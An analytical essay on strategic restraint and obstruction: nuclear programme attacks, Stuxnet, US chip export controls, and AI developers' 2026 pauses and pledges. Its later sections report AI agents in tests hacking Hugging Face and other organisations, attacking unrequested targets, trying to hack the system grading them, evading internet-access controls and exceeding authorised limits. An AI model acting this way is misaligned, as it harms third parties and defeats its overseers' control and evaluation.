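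Stopping first is safer for a side that can resume later, but its restraint is less convincing because the rival knows it can resume. Destroying weapons should be more convincing, but the United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile without persuading Soviet officials who believed, or found it useful to claim, that the work had moved elsewhere.

Nixon, Kennedy and Bush could move first because they were giving up little. That has a similar drawback, since a rival can learn little about a government's intentions from its willingness to give up something it hardly wants.

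Shared fear fits the pattern best, although it is easy to see in hindsight wherever two sides cooperated. Fallout, stray warheads and escaped germs threatened both the side that stopped and the side that followed. In 1969 and 1985, the side that stopped feared a danger that its rival either discounted or hoped to use. Even where both sides held back, neither gave up anything it expected to decide the contest between them. The hydrogen bomb would have been the closest test of whether a side would do so, but the United States chose not to stop.

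## Cases of obstructing a rival: raids, cyberattacks and export controls

Governments have sometimes tried to stop a rival's work while refusing to stop their own. The longest record is of nuclear programmes, which states have bombed or sabotaged since the Second World War.

### Which programmes states attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks and serious consideration of them were both more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign-policy interests were far apart. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict. The rerun confirmed that calculation but didn't test the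 judgments used to build the dataset, such as what counts as serious consideration.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann reports more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had already started. Fuhrmann also describes at least eight pairs of states in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear programme but held back. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans for a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Governments that held back usually feared a wider war or international condemnation.

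The same two researchers then asked whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's programme. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding rests on very little evidence, since *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two such attacks, both by Israel.

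The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to building a bomb. An attack is hardest to justify at that stage, because the danger is still distant and the attacker may have misread the other side's plans. A state that waits for better evidence will face a programme that is larger, more dispersed and easier to rebuild.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. This fits the statistical pattern that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programs of countries they have fought before, but it also suggests that a lack of past fighting can stop being reassuring within months.

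### Heavy water in Norway

German scientists needed heavy water for their planned reactor, and their only source was a plant in occupied Norway. A British raid failed in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, and Allied bombing that November set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann. Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water home, but in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

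The attacks made a shortage worse, but they did not provoke Germany into a much larger nuclear effort. They had no effect on bargaining, since the Allies were already demanding unconditional surrender. They probably removed little danger, because German leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. The Allies confirmed this only late in the war, so the raids were a reasonable precaution given what they knew in 1943.

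### China's bomb, which the United States let happen

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively, and his government seriously considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force. During the Moscow talks that produced the 1963 test ban, his envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

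The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, so it gained no delay, but it also did not provoke China into building a larger or better hidden one. China promised on the day of its first test never to use nuclear weapons first, and its arsenal stayed small for decades. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to begin repairing relations, which would have been much harder if the United States had bombed China in 1964.

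This is only one case, and it could have ended worse. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, so one rival's restraint did not remove the risk of war with another. Still, the disaster that Kennedy feared did not happen. Historians who judge an attack by the years of delay it gained can easily forget to ask how dangerous those years would have been without it.

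### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel had already tried diplomacy, sabotage and, by most accounts, the assassination of scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* concludes that the killings had no material effect on the programme.

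The time the raid gained depends on how quickly Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium. *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) gathers the estimates below. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed at each rate to make 5 kilograms, roughly the minimum for a sophisticated bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
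|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | About 10 weeks |

These times all assume that Iraq could have taken the plutonium without anyone stopping it. Reiter doubts this. French technicians worked at the site every day, international inspectors visited, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it noticed the diversion. On this view, the reactor Israel destroyed was a poor route to a bomb.

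Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme, which Reiter reports grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and eventually put him in charge. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere.

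Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 attack on the reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Reiter thinks it goes too far to say that Iraq's weapons programme began only after the attack, since Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. If he was already determined to have one, the raid did less to create the danger, though it may still have made him spend more on the programme and hide it better. Tamsett defends the raid on the grounds that uranium enrichment, Iraq's substitute for the reactor, had not produced a weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably have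 had no bomb by then even without the raid, because its scientists had not solved the problems of designing one. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

The raid also removed a source of leverage. France had controlled the reactor's fuel and had people on the site, but it refused to rebuild the reactor after the attack. Iraq then had a hidden programme that no outsider could threaten to cut off. The Arms Control Association points out that American bombing in 1991 missed important parts of that programme. Inspectors dismantled what remained, which they had the authority to do only because Iraq had lost a war.

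### When a delay makes things worse

An attack can reduce the danger for a few years and increase it afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 5% chance of completing a weapon each year. An attack stops all work for two years, but the state then tries harder and its yearly chance rises to 10%.

After three years, the chance that the state has a weapon is 10% if the rival attacked and 14% if it did not. After ten years, it is 57% with the attack and 40% without. The attack lowers the cumulative risk for slightly less than four years and raises it after that. An attacker therefore benefits only if something else happens in the meantime, such as an agreement, a change of government or another attack.

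A target's response to an attack may depend on how advanced its nuclear programme is. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with a small programme may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered every stage of making nuclear material may speed up. States in between could respond in either way. Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there have been too few attacks to test it properly.

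### Syria in 2007

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 fits the first part of that hypothesis. North Korea had helped build the reactor, which was not yet operating. Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he expected a severe political backlash and declined. Few leaders condemned the Israeli raid.

The delay seems to have been permanent. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor. The Arms Control Association says this is because Syria lacked the scientific capacity to rebuild. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and then refused most further requests, so outsiders lost the chance to learn more about the programme. The jihadist group Islamic State seized the area in 2014 and might have captured a working reactor if the site had not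 been destroyed.

Syria was an unusually favourable target because its nuclear programme depended on one site and a foreign supplier, and the country was in no position to fight Israel over the loss.

### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010 and generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The Arms Control Association estimates that the attack delayed Iran by months. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges and kept adding more, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

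Iran did not expel inspectors over the Stuxnet attack, so foreign governments could still follow its nuclear programme. Negotiations also continued and led to a 2015 agreement that capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%. Sanctions and a new Iranian president probably mattered more to that outcome than Stuxnet did. The sabotage did not prevent the agreement, perhaps because no one admitted to the attack and so no one had to answer for it publicly.

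Iran escalated more clearly after later sabotage. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. In April 2021 an explosion cut power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to the 90% used in weapons than before. The attack gave Iran a reason to take that step, though it may already have wanted one.

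### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need about three to six months to make a bomb if it decided to, and afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). The strikes added about six months, based on the midpoint of each range.

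A second war began on 28 February 2026, and two months later the American estimate had not changed. One reason was that most American strikes hit conventional forces. Another may have been that few major nuclear targets remained that an attacker could readily and safely destroy. Iran also still had its uranium. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) puts the stock before the first strikes at 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, believed most of it was intact.

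Inspectors have lacked a full view of Iran's nuclear program for longer than the strikes were estimated to delay it. Before June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Iran let them back into some undamaged sites that autumn but never into the bombed ones, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported at the time. By November 2026, the only site the agency had recently been able to enter was the Bushehr power plant. It could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

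On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and the plant was not inspected. Seventeen months later, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

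There is less evidence that Iran is now trying harder to build a weapon. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports. This is reassuring about the bombed sites but is little evidence about any hidden ones. Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* mentions calls within Iran to reconsider its stated opposition to nuclear weapons. The second war killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had publicly declared such weapons forbidden.

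Bargaining has become harder. Both campaigns began while Iran and the United States were negotiating, the first two days before the next round of talks in 2025 and the second two days after the latest round in 2026. Iran therefore has little reason to think that negotiating will protect it. It now says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met its conditions. Talks in Islamabad failed to settle whether Iran may enrich uranium, and by mid-November 2026 negotiations on limits to its nuclear activity had not begun.

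In July 2026, American analysts judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

A defender of the strikes could reply that Iran still has no known nuclear weapon and has lost most of its enrichment capacity, which may prove to be the more important result. But although the strikes gained the attackers time, they also left them much less able to tell how much. The estimate of nine months to a year depends on where the uranium is and what Iran is doing with it, and nobody outside Iran can now check either.

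### Denying China advanced chips

A state can also obstruct a rival by refusing to sell it what it needs. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department said it wanted to keep China from using them for military systems, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls came much more from fear that a rival would win than from fear of a shared disaster. In these statements, neither the department nor Sullivan mentioned the danger that a developer might lose control of an AI system.

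The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on selling AI chips to China. Nvidia made weaker versions of its chips for the Chinese market, and in 2023 the government banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing performance, in return for 25%. Trading access for revenue makes the government hard to believe when it calls the same chips an unacceptable danger.

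The controls have reduced China's access to computing power without ending it. The research group Epoch AI and its collaborators estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, although the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for his company than money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had less general knowledge than the best American systems because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

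Chinese AI companies have a motive to blame chip shortages for their shortcomings, but DeepSeek's results suggest that the shortage is real and that engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, because the export rules mostly cover where chips go, not who uses them remotely.

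China also gets advanced chips through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range matters as much as its midpoint, because smuggled chips both add to China's capacity and make it harder for outsiders to measure. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

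### Substitution and retaliation

China responded to the controls by spending more on replacements, much as Iraq did after Osirak. In 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, worth about $47 billion. It had been pursuing self-sufficiency since at least 2014, so the controls cannot explain the whole effort, but they gave Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic chips even though they were worse. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale.

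Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 advanced ones that year. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which uses much more electricity. China still lacks the machines that print the finest circuits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but that it had not yet produced working chips. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones.

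If that forecast is right, denying China these machines gains several years, far more than most attacks on nuclear plants did. It also kills no one, and the United States can reverse it. But its effect is temporary, and it encourages China to end its dependence. Once China can make enough good chips, the United States will lose both the ability to cut off supply and a useful way of estimating how much computing power China has. France lost a similar position in Iraq when Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor.

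US export controls have had a mixed effect on bargaining. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025, after the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, and the two sides suspended the blacklist extension and the rare earth controls for a year. Both governments therefore had restrictions they could trade away. At their first official talks on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese diplomats used part of the meeting to complain about the US restrictions.

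### Safety or only a lead

Amodei argued in January 2025 that export controls could determine whether China matches the United States in powerful AI or falls behind, at least for a time. A longer lead could make everyone safer if the leader used it to be careful, as the leader does in the 2016 model of a race between teams.

Export controls on China can make it easier for American developers to slow down, but they do not require a slowdown and are not enough by themselves to cause one. American developers also race each other, and restricting China does not change that. An American firm with a Chinese rival a year behind and an American rival a month behind can delay only a month before the American rival catches up.

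Export controls could also make the follower less careful, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests. A Chinese laboratory short of chips may use those it has on catching up rather than on safety. This would be hard to test, because Chinese and American laboratories differ in many ways besides their supply of chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes strict controls on different grounds. He says that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban builds up Huawei. Supporters of the controls answer that a chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it arrives, whereas sales may never give the United States the promised influence. Both sides are mainly arguing about who will lead. If safety were the aim, it would make sense for the United States to ask for something in return for chips, such as inspections of the data centres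 that use them. In the H20 and H200 deals, it asked for a share of the revenue instead.

### Has any state attacked an AI project?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state attacking an AI project to slow it down. The closest events had other purposes. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but the centres provided general cloud services, and Iran was striking many targets across the Gulf at the time. The damage suggests that governments will treat data centres as targets once a war has begun. Espionage to steal a developer's model is also hostile, but it speeds up the thief without slowing the victim.

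The threat of sabotage behind MAIM depends on a kind of attack that no state is known to have tried. The lack of known cases is good evidence that there have been no missile strikes, which are difficult to hide, but covert sabotage could have gone unnoticed. Iranian engineers were replacing broken centrifuges for months before anyone identified Stuxnet. AI training runs fail for many innocent reasons, so a developer might not recognise an attack, or might not want to tell its investors or rivals about it.

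## AI developers' pauses and pledges, and how rivals responded

No state is known to have attacked an AI project, but several AI developers have held back their own projects, usually after something had gone wrong. Anthropic has also tried to persuade its rivals to slow down, but there is no public sign that any has done so in response.

### From the 2023 letter to conditional promises

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts. The signatories wanted a pause that covered every major developer and that outsiders could verify, but they had no way to bring one about, and no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company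 four months later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra months. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument has some merit, since a pause is worth more if researchers can use it. But it also gives a developer a reason to keep postponing a slowdown, because nobody can say in advance when models will be worth stopping to study.

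Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the 2016 model of a race between teams, the size of the leader's lead likewise limits how cautious it can be. The new policy therefore constrains Anthropic least in a close race, which is when that model predicts the most danger.

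A month later, protesters asked developers to commit to stopping AI research if every other developer in the world did the same. *Open Thread 424*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

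A developer that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree, so outsiders learn little about the developer from the promise. It could still be useful if all the leading developers made it and could check on each other, because they could then stop on an agreed date without anyone going first.

### Pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

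Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September, OpenAI also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent evaded controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

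A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

| Developer and date in 2026 | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos model | Fear of misuse |
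| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed its own models' breaches |
| OpenAI, late September | Most work on its most capable models | Agents that evaded controls or probed government sites |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
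| Anthropic, November to January | Start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

A developer whose agents are attacking other companies has reasons to pause them even if no rival does the same, including lawsuits, angry customers and the danger to its own systems. Such a pause is therefore little evidence of whether the developer would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. The pause can still influence rivals by showing them that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

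Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response to OpenAI's pauses. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are weak evidence, because the developers had probably finished most of the training before OpenAI paused. A rival could also have slowed its training without telling anyone.

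### Amodei's September proposal

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei directly tried to change what rivals did. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

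He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

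Anthropic committed only to the first step, which didn't require it to slow down. But embedded evaluators could make a later slowdown more believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms can hold each other to a safe speed only if they discover cheating soon enough, and an evaluator inside a rival could help them discover it sooner.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match the offer of embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in September. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows Meta was willing to hold back a product, but it was not a response to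 Amodei.

President Trump rejected guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but that month he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Beijing agreed to talks with Washington about AI, but neither government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.

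Rivals were thus quicker to match Anthropic's openness than to match any slowdown. A company can admit evaluators without losing its lead, though it gives up some privacy, and it may look as though it has something to hide if it refuses.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. He adds that no incident prompted the delay.

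Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei as saying that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research, will join them. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the move of more than 100 people as already complete.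 Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He hopes that responsible practices will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for things that recruits notice, such as a large safety team, but it is less likely to work for a slowdown, because many researchers want to work on the most capable models.

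Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can pull others towards better safety most strongly when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also encourages them to race to superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a company that is behind can still pull others towards better safety, though less strongly, which weakens the argument that it must stay ahead.

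On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Tech Trenches, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. The statement contained no capability threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Two leading rivals now say they want limits, but the statement is not evidence that OpenAI slowed because Anthropic had.

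### Why outsiders doubted the delay

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. News coverage such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the announcement.

According to Tech Trenches, the timing fits a longer pattern of AI companies warning of danger close to a product launch or a share sale. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The new rules Amodei wants would also be easier to meet for a company with Anthropic's money than for a laboratory trying to catch up, though he would apply them only to companies at or near the frontier.

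What Anthropic told the public also differed from what it asked for in private. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic official later said the company would revise that part. Amodei's November essay instead supports letting regulators block models and letting states go further than federal law.

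The delay may still have been real. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, and even the Tech Trenches blogger believes that Anthropic moved something. Six weeks of better security would also be just as useful if the motive were commercial. The motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do next. If it slows down because caution is good for business, rivals should expect it to speed up again when caution starts to lose it money.

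A signal is most convincing when an insincere company would lose too much by copying it. The table applies this test to several possible acts. The judgments about who could check each act assume that embedded evaluators have the access Amodei describes.

| Act | What the developer gives up | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a training run by six weeks | Part of its lead | Evaluators, if they knew the original date |
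| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Two weeks of faster research | Evaluators with access to usage records |
| Moving senior capability researchers to safety work | Their time | Evaluators and the researchers themselves |
| Holding back a finished model for months | Sales and part of its lead | Customers, once they know the model exists |
| Letting evaluators publish without the company's approval | Control over secrets and bad news | Everyone |

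Anthropic has already done something like the fourth. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was longer and easier to observe than the six-week delay. But Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research during those months, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development.

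Outside evaluation has also had one early test. The research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported in November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed around 80% of this acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings gave outside support to Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so rivals could not judge it.

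A developer could make its next delay more credible by telling evaluators the planned date of a training run well in advance and letting them publish both the planned and actual dates. Evaluators could make the 14-day rule more credible by publishing a record of which research projects used the new model. According to Tech Trenches, the essay says that an evaluator could judge whether work counts as safety research, but it doesn't say that anyone checks whether the two-week period is observed.

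### The dispute over stopping alone

Some critics thought Anthropic should stop unilaterally. Scott Alexander argued against this in the autumn of 2026, in a post called *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He had long supported a negotiated pause, and his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who respond to proposals for a mutual pause by attacking a unilateral one.

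Alexander, quoted by Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, defines supporters of SURA as people who believe that companies worried about AI risk must stop even if others continue. They also believe that worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own. He says supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

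Alexander compares two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he considers best but unlikely. Plan C covers everything else. In its most ambitious form, the companies most worried about AI would build up a lead, stop near the most dangerous point to make their system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. He argues that SURA would take the most worried people and companies out of the race, ruining Plan C for a small chance at Plan A. He also thinks it would make Plan A less likely.

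Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail, and says Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for that failure. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone worried about AI stopped work, but doubts that this tells one person or company what to do. He thinks that people who resign while warning the public make a pause more likely, and that moderate versions of SURA may even help Plan C. He also thinks it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it anyway.

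The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading laboratory stop training frontier models and say that it will resume if the others don't follow. It would move its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with every other company. It could then adapt the definition as others joined.

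This is a conditional slowdown. A leader loses little from one in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms see each other's speed immediately, but a laboratory that paused in 2026 might wait months to learn whether its rivals had slowed. Keeping its staff ready to resume would reduce the laboratory's losses from pausing, but would also make the pause less convincing.

Irving also disputes the idea that a company will more readily promise to pause if others do than pause first. A company that makes such a promise has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, using ambiguous evidence that companies rarely act on. His own plan requires a similar judgment about when to resume, but the company is already paused while it is unsure, whereas a company that has promised to follow others keeps racing.

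Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, since in both cases people who think they are "the good guys" speed up to stay ahead of everyone else. He prefers to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because if two groups each believe they are the safer one, both will race. Tan's "saviour premium" describes the same incentive.

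### Which disagreements are about facts

This argument is partly about definitions. Alexander attacks a unilateral stop with no fallback, while Irving defends a pause that ends if nobody follows, so both can be right.

Some of the others disagree about moral principles. Someone who believes it is always wrong to help build a potentially lethal technology will not change their mind because Plan C has a good chance of success. Better forecasts would not settle Buterin's objection completely either, since he also cares about who gets to decide everyone else's future.

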